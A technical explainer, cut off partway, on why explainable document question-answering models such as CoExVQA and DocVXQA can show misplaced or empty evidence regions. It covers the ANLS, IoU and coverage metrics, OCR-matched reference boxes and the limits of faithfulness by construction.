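# Right answers, wrong evidence: misplaced and empty answer regions in explainable document question answering

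## What a document question-answering model shows as its evidence

Document visual question answering, or DocVQA, is the task of answering a written question from the image of a document page. The page may be an invoice, a letter or a form, often scanned, and the answer is usually a number or a few words that appear on it. Some models also mark part of the page, with a box or coloured shading, as the source of the answer, so that a person can check the result without reading the whole page.

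*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of this kind, CoExVQA, and shows some of its errors. In one, the page is a scanned bill and the question is "What is the total bill amount?" The model answered "$1,000.00", but the correct total is 262.05. A red box on the page marks the region from which the model produced its answer, and that region contains no readable text.

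Here the answer and the box are both wrong, and anyone who glances at the page will notice. A correct answer with an equally misplaced box is harder to deal with, and even to describe, because whether an answer is correct or a box is misplaced depends on how one measures it.

### The task and its two datasets

*DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) introduced the dataset that gave the task its name. The dataset has 50,000 questions on 12,767 page images, taken from 6,071 documents in the Industry Documents Library of the University of California, San Francisco. The documents come from the tobacco, food, drug, fossil fuel and chemical industries. Most date from 1960 to 2000, and they include typed, printed and handwritten text. The authors picked the pages by hand, favouring tables, forms, lists and figures over running text. Remote workers then wrote questions about each page and copied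 the answers from it word for word. Other workers answered the same questions without seeing the first answers, and the authors reviewed the mismatches. The average answer is about two words long.

Workers copied DocVQA's answers from the page, but as De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) note in *DocAttriBench*, the dataset has no bounding boxes to show where each answer appears. Anyone who wants a reference region (the place on the page that counts as holding the answer) has to construct one afterwards. Indrehus and colleagues did this with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns the text in an image into characters with positions. Their procedure searches the OCR output for a line that matches the known answer and draws a box around the first good match.

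In a check of 200 results by eye, about 86 percent were acceptable. Half of the 28 failures had no box, and the other half had a box in the wrong place. Better OCR would not remove another source of error. If an invoice shows the same figure as subtotal and as total, the first match may be the wrong one. So when a model's region misses the reference region, the reference is sometimes wrong.

The second dataset, PFL-DocVQA, is more than six times as large and much more uniform. In *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering*, Tito, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) assembled 336,842 question-answer pairs on 117,661 pages of invoices from 6,574 providers, the companies that issue them. They wanted to study privacy, in particular whether a trained model leaks the identity of those companies. They generated the questions from labelled fields, such as the provider's name and its value on a given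 invoice, rather than having people write them while looking at a page. They turned each label into a question using templates, which a language model then rephrased for variety. The dataset includes OCR transcripts of the images.

### From pixels to an answer

Most current models first cut the page image into a grid of small squares called patches. An encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a decoder uses those lists to write the answer piece by piece. CoExVQA uses 512 patches, which makes a grid of roughly 20 by 26 on a letter-size page. Each patch is a little under half an inch across and covers two or three lines of single-spaced text. Pix2Struct, the Google model that CoExVQA builds on, uses 4,096 patches in the version that Indrehus and colleagues use for comparison, so each patch is about as tall as one line.

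The two common ways to display evidence are heatmaps and boxes. A heatmap scores each patch in the grid for its relevance to the question, so it can be no finer than the patches. At 512 patches, it may well be unable to separate a total from the tax line above it. A box is defined by four numbers for position and size, and its edges can fall anywhere.

Models also differ in whether they receive the document's text as input. An OCR-based model receives the recognised words and their coordinates, usually together with the image. If it copies a word into its answer, that word can be traced to a place on the page. But the OCR software's misreadings can pass straight into the answer, as Souibgui, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *DocVXQA*. An OCR-free model, such as Pix2Struct, receives only the pixels and learns during training to produce text from them. No step in it records where a word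 is on the page. Getting a region from such a model requires adding a component that computes one or applying a separate technique to the trained model.

An easier method with large general-purpose models that accept images is to ask for box coordinates along with the answer. De Grandis and colleagues test models this way, as do Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) in *CiteVQA*, a benchmark of long documents.

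### Post-hoc and self-explainable, plausible and faithful

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate computation run after the model has answered. One can plot the model's attention, which is the set of weights it uses to combine the patches, or trace gradients, which measure how much a small change at each spot would alter the output. One can also cover parts of the page in turn and see how the answer changes. Souibgui and colleagues find that attention maps are a poor guide on documents because they are noisy and tend to highlight every occurrence of the answer on the page, without indicating why the model gave that answer.

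A self-explainable model produces the region as a step in answering. DocVXQA, proposed by Souibgui and colleagues, computes a mask over the page and then answers from the masked image. CoExVQA predicts a heatmap, then a box, and answers from the contents of the box. Coordinates that a general-purpose model writes next to its answer fit neither description well, because the model's design does not force the answer to depend on them. Indrehus and colleagues make this objection to Shikra and Kosmos-2, two earlier models that write out locations.

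*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates two standards for judging an explanation, such as an answer region. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. It can meet either standard without meeting the other. For example, a program could take a model's answer, find the same string in the OCR output and draw a box around it. The box would look right nearly every time the answer was right, but it would carry no information about how the model reached the answer. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

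The empty box on the bill, by contrast, is unconvincing but in one sense faithful, because CoExVQA's decoder receives no part of the page outside the box. Indrehus and colleagues describe the decoding in their failed examples as faithful to the predicted region. But the box contains no text, so the model cannot have read an amount of money there, and the box is misleading about where the answer came from. The amount presumably came from the question and the model's prior knowledge from training.

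Both are reasonable meanings of "faithful". According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), existing measures of faithfulness can give conflicting results for the same explanation, partly because they rest on different assumptions about what the explanation is meant to show about the model.

### Four combinations of answer and region

The answer and the region can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. CoExVQA's published predictions include examples of three of them.

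| | Region on the right spot | Region somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "Vanderbilt University", with the box on the printed name | Correct answer, with the box on blank paper, a logo or another line |
| Wrong answer | "10,646" where the page has "10,596", with the box on the correct figure | "$1,000.00" where the bill has "262.05", with no text in the box |

"Right for the wrong reasons" describes only the upper right cell. Ma and colleagues call that case attribution hallucination and point out that a benchmark that scores only the answer cannot detect it.

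A person has a better chance of catching the failure in the lower right cell, because the region itself reveals the error. In a small study by Indrehus and colleagues, 17 participants saw the answers together with the box and heatmap, and they mistook wrong answers for correct ones only 9 percent of the time. That rate is based on two wrong examples, so it is suggestive at most. The failure in the lower left cell is milder still, because although the model misread the figure, the box shows the user where the correct one is.

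Cases in the upper right cell are a problem even though the answer is correct. A user who does not already know the answer cannot confirm it from a box on blank paper, and a box on a believable but wrong line may seem to confirm it. A model that reached one correct answer without using the relevant text may also fail on another document where its guess is wrong.

The table sorts only by the box's position, which doesn't show whether the model relied on the region inside it. In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) define four similar cases for questions about photographs, but they test reliance instead of using a box. They run the model three times: with all the objects in the picture, with only those relevant to the question, and with only the irrelevant ones. An answer counts as well grounded if it stays the same in the second run and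 changes in the third. By that standard, an answer could be badly grounded even if its box sat exactly on the reference region.

### Scoring the answer

The usual score for answers is average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), which Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* for questions about text in photographs. Mathew and colleagues adopted it for DocVQA because OCR always makes some mistakes, and exact matching would give no credit to an answer with one wrong character.

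The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives a normalized distance, NL, between 0 and 1. The score s for one question is then

s = 1 − NL if NL is below 0.5, and s = 0 otherwise.

When annotators accepted several answers, the best match counts. ANLS is the mean of s over all questions, and the version in *InfographicVQA* (2021) ignores case. Biten and colleagues explain the cut-off by assuming that a model that gets half of the answer wrong has picked the wrong text, while a smaller error more likely comes from misreading the right text.

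ANLS can give a wrong number partial credit, as the misread figure in the table shows. The question asked for the 1987 expenses for publications. "10,646" and "10,596" have six characters each, counting the comma, and differ in the fourth and fifth. Two substitutions over six characters give an NL of 0.33 and a score of 0.67. Exact-match accuracy, the stricter measure that Mathew and colleagues report alongside ANLS, gives 0.

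Partial credit makes sense for a misspelt surname, which a reader can still recognise, but a wrong digit turns a number into a different number. If the model had answered "962.05" for the bill of 262.05, it would have scored 0.83 despite an error of 700. *Where is this coming from?* (Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the correct answer is "up to 12 milligrams". The answer "up to 1z milligrams" scores 0.95 although it has lost the quantity, while "up to 12 mgs", which has the right quantity, scores only about 0.6.

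Human volunteers reach an ANLS of 0.981 on DocVQA and match an accepted answer exactly 94.36 percent of the time. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that by January 2025 the best model on the public leaderboard was within two points of human performance. The ANLS calculation doesn't use the page, so an answer gets the same score whether the model read it off the correct line or produced it from prior knowledge.

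### Scoring the region

Indrehus and colleagues use three measures to compare the answer region, which the model presents, with the reference region. Coverage is the share of the reference region that lies inside the answer region. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The area ratio is the area of the answer region divided by that of the reference region, and measures only size.

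A reference region 100 units wide and 20 high, about the shape of a short printed amount, has an area of 2,000. A 300 by 60 box that contains it has an area of 18,000. The shared area is 2,000 and the combined area is 18,000, so coverage is 1, IoU is 0.11 and the area ratio is 9. A box the same size as the reference but placed one line lower shares no area with it. The table adds a third box, also the same size as the reference, shifted sideways by half its width.

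| Answer region | Coverage | IoU | Area ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 by 60, containing the reference | 1 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 100 by 20, one line lower | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 by 20, half its width to the side | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |

The third box cuts the amount in two, yet its IoU is three times that of the box that shows the whole amount. IoU measures fit strictly, but a person checking a number may care less about fit than about having the number in view. Coverage has the opposite weakness, since a box around the entire page would always score 1. Indrehus and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained a version without a penalty on area. Its average coverage was 0.87, with an IoU of 0.02 and an area ratio of 334.

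Their best version on DocVQA averages 0.37, 0.06 and 19.5 on the same three measures. Even with an area ratio of 19.5, the predicted regions take up less than 3 percent of the page, because the reference regions often hold a single word.

None of the three measures distinguishes the box one line lower from a box of the same size on blank paper in the far corner. Both score zero on coverage and IoU. But they are very different to a user, because the next line of an invoice probably contains another amount, which may look like a good source.

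Sorting results into the four cells therefore requires a cut-off, and the choice of measure affects which cell a case falls into. The 300 by 60 box counts as correctly placed if the rule uses coverage, but as misplaced if it requires an IoU of at least 0.5. Indrehus and colleagues avoid a cut-off for regions and report averages by answer quality. Average coverage is 0.70 for the 1,968 answers that score at least 0.75, and 0.13 for the 2,601 that score below 0.5. The answer "10,646", which scores 0.67, would belong to a small group in between. Better answers have better regions on average. But several hundred correct answers could still have regions that miss the reference entirely, and the average of 0.70 doesn't show how many do, or how often the OCR-made reference was misplaced.

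## How models choose the region they highlight

DocVXQA and CoExVQA learn during training which part of the page to keep, and then answer from that part. EaGERS, which needs no training, divides the page into a grid and keeps the cells that best match a written explanation. General-purpose models write the region's coordinates as text next to the answer. All of these methods can include blank paper and irrelevant print in the region, though the error occurs at different steps. For DocVXQA and CoExVQA, part of the problem comes from the data used to train them to select a region.

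### A mask over the page

DocVXQA runs the Pix2Struct network twice. On the first pass, the network receives the whole page and the question. A small added network, the mask head, then gives each patch of the page a score between 0 and 1, using the encoded patch, its position and the decoder's attention. These scores form a mask. Multiplying the page image by the mask leaves patches with scores near 1 visible and erases those with scores near 0. On the second pass, the network receives the masked page and the question and writes the answer.

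No label in training shows where the answer is. Instead, Souibgui and colleagues start from the information bottleneck, an objective from information theory:

minimise β · I(X; X⊙M) − I(X⊙M; Y)

Y is the correct answer and X⊙M is the masked page. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The objective favours a masked page that keeps little of the original but is still enough to predict the answer, and β sets the balance between the two.

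In practice, the method uses stand-ins for both quantities. The information that the masked page carries about the answer equals H(Y) − H(Y | X⊙M). H(Y), the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the page, doesn't depend on the mask, so increasing the information only requires reducing H(Y | X⊙M), the uncertainty that remains after seeing the masked page. Cross-entropy (CE), the usual training loss for text, approximates this remaining uncertainty and falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability.

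For the information that the mask retains about the page, the authors first tried a direct estimate. It didn't work as they had hoped, perhaps because it was too sensitive to its settings on large images. They replaced it with a penalty on the mask itself, which one can write as

L1 = Σ |M(i,j)| + Σ |M(i+1,j) − M(i,j)| + Σ |M(i,j+1) − M(i,j)|

The sum over M(i,j) grows with the size of the mask. The sums over differences grow when neighbouring patches have very different scores, so they favour solid blocks over scattered patches.

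Trained with only these losses, the mask often shrank to the answer itself and left out the context, such as the label that shows what a number means. The authors therefore added a loss that pulls the mask towards a heatmap, Mp, from ColPali, a model built to retrieve the document pages that match a query. The full objective is

loss = γ · MSE(Mp, M) + β · L1 + CE(Y, Ŷ)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two maps, Ŷ is the model's answer, γ is 0.5 and β is 5. The authors trained the model with and without each addition and tested it on DocVQA.

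| Losses used in training | Accuracy | ANLS | Share of pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 0.51 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| CE and L1 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| CE, L1 and the ColPali heatmap | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

Cross-entropy alone doesn't penalize large masks, so the mask keeps the whole page. Adding the size penalty shrinks the mask to 2 percent of the pixels, and accuracy falls to 0.19. Adding the ColPali heatmap makes the mask more than ten times as large and restores about 60 percent of the lost accuracy. Most of the area DocVXQA highlights is therefore there because of ColPali. The ablation doesn't show why the larger mask helps. It may supply useful context, as the authors think, or it may just be more likely to include the answer.

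The mask can include blank paper because an empty patch contains nothing that could mislead the decoder, so keeping it barely changes the cross-entropy. The size penalty favours dropping blank patches, but the MSE term favours keeping them wherever ColPali's heatmap is high. The smoothness terms also favour filling the gap between two highlighted words.

Souibgui and colleagues acknowledge that the mask can highlight background, and they show an extreme case in which a question about a research budget produced a map with large empty areas. After the mask head has run, they discard every patch whose encoding has a variance below 0.01, since the background of a document is usually blank. They then group the remaining patches into connected regions, draw a box around each and keep the three boxes with the highest scores. The boxes are easier to read than ragged patches, but they can bring back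 a little of the background because a rectangle around an irregular cluster also covers its empty corners.

A variance filter can't remove the wrong line of text, and cross-entropy may not rule it out either. In an example with the question "What is the total amount?", the authors remark that the model would answer with whatever number it was shown. If the right figure also appears elsewhere on the page, a mask over that copy would satisfy the loss just as well.

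### A heatmap and then a box

DocVXQA's single mask has to cover both the answer and the context that explains it. Indrehus and colleagues separate the two in CoExVQA, which works in five steps:

1. The encoder turns the page x and the question q into a list of numbers for each patch, the embeddings: E = Enc(x, q).
2. A small network, P_Q, scores the relevance of each patch to the question. The result is the evidence heatmap: Ĥ = σ(P_Q(E, q)), where σ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1.
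3. A gate adjusts the embeddings according to the heatmap: Ẽ = E ⊙ (1 + s) + t. Two further small networks compute the scale s and the shift t from Ĥ.
4. Another network, P_A, predicts the answer region: b̂ = P_A(Ẽ, q). The output is four numbers, for the centre, width and height of a box, as fractions of the page.
5. The model cuts the page down to the box and reads it again: ŷ = Dec(Enc(Cut(x, b̂), q), q).

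The cut has two versions. The mask version hides everything outside the box and leaves the box's contents in place, while the crop version enlarges those contents to the full input size. The crop version gives much better answers, and the main results use it.

The decoder receives nothing from outside the box, but the network that predicts the box still receives patches that the heatmap scores at zero, because the gate between the heatmap and the box rescales the embeddings without deleting any. The box can therefore land where the heatmap's scores are low. Indrehus and colleagues tested the gate separately, with the decoder's loss switched off. Raising the weight on heatmap training from 0 to 1 increased coverage from 0.144 to 0.156. With a simpler gate that only multiplied the embeddings, the same change reduced coverage from 0.141 to 0.123. These differences are small, apparently between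 single training runs, and they suggest that a better-trained heatmap does little to improve the box's position.

Training compares the heatmap with a retrieval heatmap H, and the box with a reference region b:

L_heatmap = MSE(Ĥ, H)

L_overlap = 1 − GIoU(b̂, b)

L_centre = the distance between the centres of b̂ and b

L_area = (√(area of b̂ / area of b) − 1)²

Generalized IoU (GIoU) is the ordinary IoU of the two boxes minus a penalty, which is the share of the smallest rectangle containing both boxes that neither box covers. Ordinary IoU is zero for every pair of boxes that don't touch, so it gives the network no signal about which way to move the predicted box. GIoU keeps falling as the boxes move apart. The total loss is a weighted sum of five terms. In the best run on DocVQA, the weights were 0.5 for the heatmap, 2.5 for overlap, 2 for the centre, 0.02 for area and 0.25 for the cross-entropy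 of the answer.

The table compares the box losses for three predicted boxes, using the weights of the best run. The reference region is again 100 units wide and 20 high, on a page of 850 by 1,100 units with lines 25 units apart.

| Predicted box | L_overlap | L_centre | L_area | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 by 60, centred on the reference | 0.89 | 0 | 4 | 2.30 |
| 100 by 20, one line lower | 1.11 | 0.02 | 0 | 2.82 |
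| 100 by 20, 600 to the side and 800 lower | 1.99 | 1.01 | 0 | 7.01 |

A box nine times too large has a lower loss than a tight box on the next line. If a tight box that misses lands one line off, the large box has the lower expected loss whenever the tight box's chance of hitting the right line is below about 18 percent. That threshold rises if misses land further away. CoExVQA's average area ratio of 19.5 is what one would expect from a network that often can't find the exact line. But with weights of 1 for overlap, 1.5 for the centre and 0.1 for area, as in some of the other runs, the tight box on the wrong line has a lower loss than the large box.

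These box losses compare only positions and sizes, so an empty box is penalised no more than an equally distant box full of text. The network must also output four numbers for every question, so it cannot indicate that there is no answer. When two places on the page are equally likely, the expected centre loss is the same at either place and at every point on the line between them, including any blank space. Only the overlap loss rewards choosing one of the two places.

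The decoder has to learn from whatever the box contains. Indrehus and colleagues gradually raise the weight of the answer loss over the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), so that the boxes can improve before the decoder starts learning from regions that miss the answer. But even the finished model's boxes cover only 37 percent of the reference region on average in validation, so the decoder probably received many crops without the answer during training. On those, it could reduce its loss only by guessing from the question and whatever else the crop showed. That would explain how a model learns to write a sum of money when its box is empty.

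### A written explanation and a vote

*Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision–Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering* (Hormazábal, Cerezo-Costas and Karatzas, 2025) describes EaGERS, which uses existing models without modifying them. It is built around Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model that accepts images. Given the page and the question, the model first writes an explanation of where to look for the answer, without giving the answer.

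The method then divides the page into a grid of 5 columns and either 5 or 10 rows. Three other models, BLIP, CLIP and ALIGN, convert the explanation and each cell into vectors. All three learned from pairs of images and text to give matching pairs similar vectors. For each model, the method ranks the cells by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the explanation's. It combines the three rankings by majority vote and breaks ties by average similarity. It keeps the top 30 percent of cells visible, rounded up (8 of 25 or 15 of 50), and paints the rest black. It then asks Qwen the question again, with the masked page and without the explanation.

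Because a fixed 30 percent of cells stay visible, the region can include blank paper. If the text of a short letter occupies only 10 of the 50 cells, at least 5 of the 15 visible cells must be empty. There is no minimum similarity, so even a cell that matches the explanation poorly is selected if it ranks in the top 30 percent.

The cells are also large. On a letter-size page with 10 rows, each is 1.7 inches wide and 1.1 inches high, enough for six lines of single-spaced text. The visible area can contain the right line and many wrong ones, without showing which one the answer came from. A cell border can also run through the answer. Widening each visible area by a margin of 15 percent improved the results with both grids, which suggests to the authors that answers do fall on the borders. The margin also raises the visible share of the page above 30 percent.

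The paper acknowledges that the model's explanation sometimes describes an irrelevant part of the page, and the vote then selects the cells that best match that wrong description. Using three models for the comparison may correct the quirks of any one of them, but it can't correct the explanation, because all three start from the same one. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens or compare any of the selected cells with reference regions.

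### Coordinates written as text

A general-purpose model can produce a box without a mask or grid by writing its coordinates. Chen, Giovannini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Document Question Answering via VLMs*, asked three models to reply in a fixed format, with the answer first and then its position as four numbers between 0 and 1,000: the left edge, the top edge, the width and the height. Such a model writes from left to right, so coordinates written after the answer can't have influenced it.

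The models' boxes were nearly all wrong, with a mean IoU between 0.011 and 0.051, although their answers had an ANLS between 0.53 and 0.74. The test set, BoundingDocs, contains only answers that appear on the page, and many of the reference regions are small, which makes IoU a harsh measure. Giving the models the positions of words on the page in the prompt hardly helped, raising the Qwen model's mean IoU from 0.048 to 0.051. But a simple program that searched the OCR text for the Qwen model's own answer reached 0.494.

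The authors attribute this to training. Object detection models learn from losses that measure distance or overlap between boxes, and so does CoExVQA. General-purpose models mostly learn to predict the next token, the unit of text they read and write, and the usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time and the correct top edge of the box is at 437. Writing 438 moves the edge by about a hundredth of an inch on a letter-size page, while writing 537 moves it 1.1 inches, or six to seven lines of single-spaced text. Both answers have one wrong digit, and the loss ignores the difference in distance.

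Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026) add in *Hi-Token* that coordinate tokens often don't state the axis or the place value. The digit 4 can be the same token whether it stands for hundreds across the page or units down it, so the model has to work out which from the context. They instead give each combination of axis, decimal place and digit its own token. According to *LocateAnything* (2026), the usual training also suits boxes poorly because the four coordinates of a box belong together, and a model that learns them as one long stream of tokens can learn combinations that span two neighbouring boxes.

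A box can also end up on blank paper if the model and the software that draws it use different units. De Grandis and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-VL learned to write coordinates in pixels, while Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 learned a scale from 0 to 1,000. On an image 1,700 pixels wide, a model that works in pixels would give the middle of the page as 850. Software that uses the 0 to 1,000 scale would draw that point 85 percent of the way across, perhaps in the right margin. A similar mistake can occur if the model gives the coordinates of the box's opposite corner and the software reads them as width and height.

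This may explain some of the low scores that Chen and colleagues found. They asked for positions on the 0 to 1,000 scale, and their model description lists Qwen2.5-VL, although the caption of their results names the older Qwen2-VL. Units can't explain all the errors, though, because most of the boxes were still wrong when De Grandis and colleagues adapted their prompts and software to each model's format.

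They also compared prompts, scoring the results by box F1, which combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of reference regions found. A box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged about 15 percent when it wrote the answer and the box together, 21 percent when it wrote only the box, and 29 percent when the prompt supplied the correct answer. Asking for both in one reply therefore made the boxes worse, but the model usually failed to find the right region even when given the answer. Larger models do better, but they can still cite empty regions. Ma and colleagues show a correct answer from Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B with citations that point to blank or incomplete crops.

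### Heatmaps from a retrieval model

The heatmaps that train DocVXQA and CoExVQA come from models built to find the right page in a collection, which is a different task from finding the right place on a page. ColPali and its relatives turn each word or part of a word in the question into a vector, and do the same for each patch of the page. Indrehus and colleagues compute the similarity of every patch to every token of the question, and keep the highest value for each patch:

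H(patch) = the maximum, over all question tokens, of similarity(token, patch)

A patch can therefore score highly by matching a single word. For "What is the total bill amount?", the map could highlight the words "Bill to" above a customer's address as well as the total. The question doesn't contain the answer, so patches can't be matched against it directly. Souibgui and colleagues concede that such heatmaps often fail to match human intuition, and they use them only as a starting point, which the mask then refines.

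The raw maps also highlighted uniform areas and the edges of the page. Indrehus and colleagues cleaned them in three steps before training. They measured how much the image varies within windows of 15 by 15 pixels and reduced the scores of windows with little variation. They then normalized the map across the page to suppress noise, and set the scores in the outer 7 percent of the page to zero.

Three sources of heatmaps were compared by how much of the answer's location fell within the highest-scoring 30 percent of each map. On the training set, the raw maps from ColQwen2.5 captured 29.7 percent, about what a random map would capture, and those from ColSmol-500M, a smaller model, captured 41.6 percent. After the clean-up, these figures rose to 74.4 and 78.4 percent, and ColSmol-500M was chosen as the heatmap source.

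Part of that gain may have little to do with the question. Answers are always in printed or written areas, so any procedure that moves the scores from blank paper to text will capture more of them, even if it picks the text at random. The paper describes overlap with the answer as only a minimum check, since the relevant context can extend over several lines. Without a comparison against a map that highlights all text, it is hard to know how much the cleaned heatmaps show about which text is relevant.

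The third source, attention maps from Pix2Struct, captured 99.9 percent after the clean-up, but that figure is probably an artefact. About 94 percent of the patches in those maps had scores near zero, so a cutoff at the top 30 percent would fall among patches with equal or nearly equal scores. If the calculation kept all the tied patches, it kept almost the whole page. The maps' precision fell from 0.0104 to 0.0065 as the share captured rose, which supports this explanation.

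The clean-up's filter for uniform areas doesn't remove logos, stamps or ruled lines, because they vary a lot within a small window. Cutting the edges can remove evidence. If the 7 percent applies to each side, the cut removes about 0.8 inches each from the top and bottom of a letter-size page, where page numbers and the first line of a letterhead are often printed. DocVQA includes questions about both.

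The two models also apply their filters at different points. DocVXQA filters the mask it produces, so a patch of plain background can't survive as a separate region. CoExVQA filters the heatmaps used in training, but not the box that the finished model predicts. Nothing checks that box for text before it reaches the decoder, so the model can pass on a box of blank paper.

### Reference boxes from string matching

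CoExVQA's box learns from the reference regions that Indrehus and colleagues made by OCR matching. They begin with Amazon Textract, a commercial OCR service. Before comparing each line with the known answer, they convert the text to lower case and replace punctuation with spaces. For numerical answers they also compare the digits alone. They accept the first line that passes one of these tests, in order of priority:

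1. The text of the line is the same as the answer.
2. The digits of the line are the same as the digits of the answer.
3. The text of the line contains the answer.
4. The digits of the line contain the digits of the answer.
5. The text of the line has a similarity to the answer of at least 0.82.
6. The digits of the line have a similarity to those of the answer of at least 0.95.

Similarity is 1 minus the normalized Levenshtein distance. The threshold is stricter for digits because numbers are short, and one wrong digit can produce a match with a different number. If no line passes, the authors repeat the search with a second program, PaddleOCR. If that fails too, the question gets no reference region and they leave it out of training, which happened with 5.8 percent of the training questions. When a line passes, they enlarge its box by 10 percent horizontally and 15 percent vertically.

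In the training set, 65.5 percent of the Textract matches came from identical text, 13.4 percent from identical digits, 18.6 percent from a line that contained the answer, and only 2 percent from approximate matching. Even exact matches can be wrong. Without punctuation, 12.50 and 1,250 have the same digits. If the answer is "10" and no line consists of that number alone, a line reading "Page 10" counts as a digit match. When the answer is part of a longer line, the reference region covers the whole line.

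The authors' check of 200 validation examples shows where the failures come from.

| Source of the box | Answer fully inside | Answer partly cut off | Wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textract | 168 | 0 | 9 |
| PaddleOCR | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The remaining 14 examples had no box. Training omits questions without a box, so the relevant error rate is 14 wrong boxes out of 186, or 7.5 percent. If the same rate holds for the roughly 37,000 boxes in the training set, about 2,800 of them mark the wrong place. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 14 errors. PaddleOCR processes the pages where Textract failed, and more than half of its boxes in the sample were wrong. In one published example on a badly degraded page, its box marked the line above the correct one.

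Indrehus and colleagues say that the failures were often due to poor images and unreadable text. Repeated strings cause errors even on a clear page. Suppose an invoice has no tax, so the subtotal and the total are both 480.00, and the question asks for the total. OCR usually lists lines from top to bottom, so the first match is the subtotal, and its position becomes the reference region. The box losses then add up to about 2.8 if the network correctly puts a tight box on the total one line below, but are zero if it puts the box on the subtotal. The answer loss can't correct this, because the decoder reads 480.00 in either place.

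The same thing happens with dates. A letter may have its date at the top and again beside a signature or in a "received" stamp, and a question about the stamp will have the date at the top as its reference region. A network can average out errors that scatter evenly around the right place, but this procedure always takes the first of several copies, so the network may learn to prefer the upper one. This preference doesn't affect the answer when the copies agree, but on an invoice with tax the upper figure is a different amount.

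The validation boxes come from the same procedure, so a model that has learned this habit gets a full coverage score on such pages. The manual check could miss the error too. The authors counted a box in the wrong region as incorrect, but a box on the subtotal contains the string 480.00, and a person comparing it with the recorded answer might easily accept it.

De Grandis and colleagues avoid many repeated strings by discarding them. To build their dataset, they divide each page into layout elements, such as paragraphs and tables, and hide one element at a time. For each they calculate

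score = log(perplexity with the element hidden) − log(perplexity with the full page)

where perplexity measures how unlikely the correct answer is according to a language model that has the page image in front of it. Hiding the only source of an answer makes the answer much less likely, which gives a high score. If the answer appears in two elements, hiding either one leaves the other readable, and both scores stay low. The authors keep a question only if the best element scores at least 0.1 and leads the next by at least 0.1.

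This doesn't help when both copies are in the same element, as the subtotal and total of an invoice often are, because the reference region is then the whole table. Discarding the ambiguous pages means the model learns from fewer wrong labels, but it also sees few pages where it would have to tell the right copy from the wrong one.

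## Why a correct answer need not come from the highlighted text

Better reference regions would put more boxes in the right place, but they wouldn't show that a model takes its answers from the text inside those boxes. CoExVQA's decoder receives only the highlighted part of the page, so it can't read an answer from anywhere else on the page. However, it could still answer correctly with little or no use of the highlighted text.

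### The case for faithfulness by construction

The design comes from text classification. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split a classifier into two networks, one that selects pieces of the text and one that predicts the label from those pieces. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, call such a model faithful by construction because the selected snippet "was the only text available to the predictor". Indrehus and colleagues make the same claim for CoExVQA.

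An answer is guaranteed to come from the highlighted region only if the rest of the page is removed before encoding. Jain and colleagues point out that the encoded form of one word can carry information from every other word in the text, and the same is true of the patches of a page. Hiding patches after encoding would therefore leave traces of the hidden text in the visible ones. CoExVQA avoids this by cropping the image itself and then encoding the crop. Indrehus and colleagues also tried two versions that needed less computation, which restrict the decoder to certain patches after encoding. With the reference region supplied, these reached an ANLS of at most 0.38, against 0.87 for the crop, which also gives the firmer guarantee. DocVXQA also alters the image before encoding, but it can fade patches rather than remove them. Multiplying a patch by a score of 0.3 makes its text fainter, but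 a network may still be able to read it.

If two pages yield exactly the same crop, CoExVQA must give the same answer to the same question about both, whatever is printed on the rest of each page. It can't take an amount from the foot of the page while displaying a box at the top. A post-hoc explanation doesn't guarantee that the answer came from the highlighted text.

The guarantee also means that if the cropped box is blank and the answer is correct, the decoder did not read the answer off the page. A blank box is much harder to interpret when it comes from a general-purpose model that writes coordinates, because the model may have read the right line and then written the wrong coordinates.

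### What the decoder has besides the crop

The decoder also has the question and what the model learned in training. Pix2Struct receives the question as text printed in a header above the page image, so the question is present even when the crop is blank. The design does not require the crop itself to contain any text.

The decoder also always produces an answer, generating up to 32 tokens and taking a highly probable one at each step. When the crop is blank, that answer is a guess. Most of these guesses will be wrong, as "$1,000.00" was, but some will be right.

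Two of CoExVQA's published successes involve questions that many people could answer without the document. One asks what AMA stands for, and the model answers "American Medical Association". The other asks what greatly reduces serious risks to health according to a Surgeon General's warning, and the model answers "quitting smoking". The box is on the right text in both cases, but the model might have given the same answers from a blank crop.

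### Information in the choice of region

The network that places the box has processed the whole page, so its choice of region can give the decoder information that the region's contents don't contain. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits, using L2X, an earlier method that trains a selector and a predictor together. The selector chose one pixel out of 784, and the predictor had to identify the digit with the other pixels hidden.

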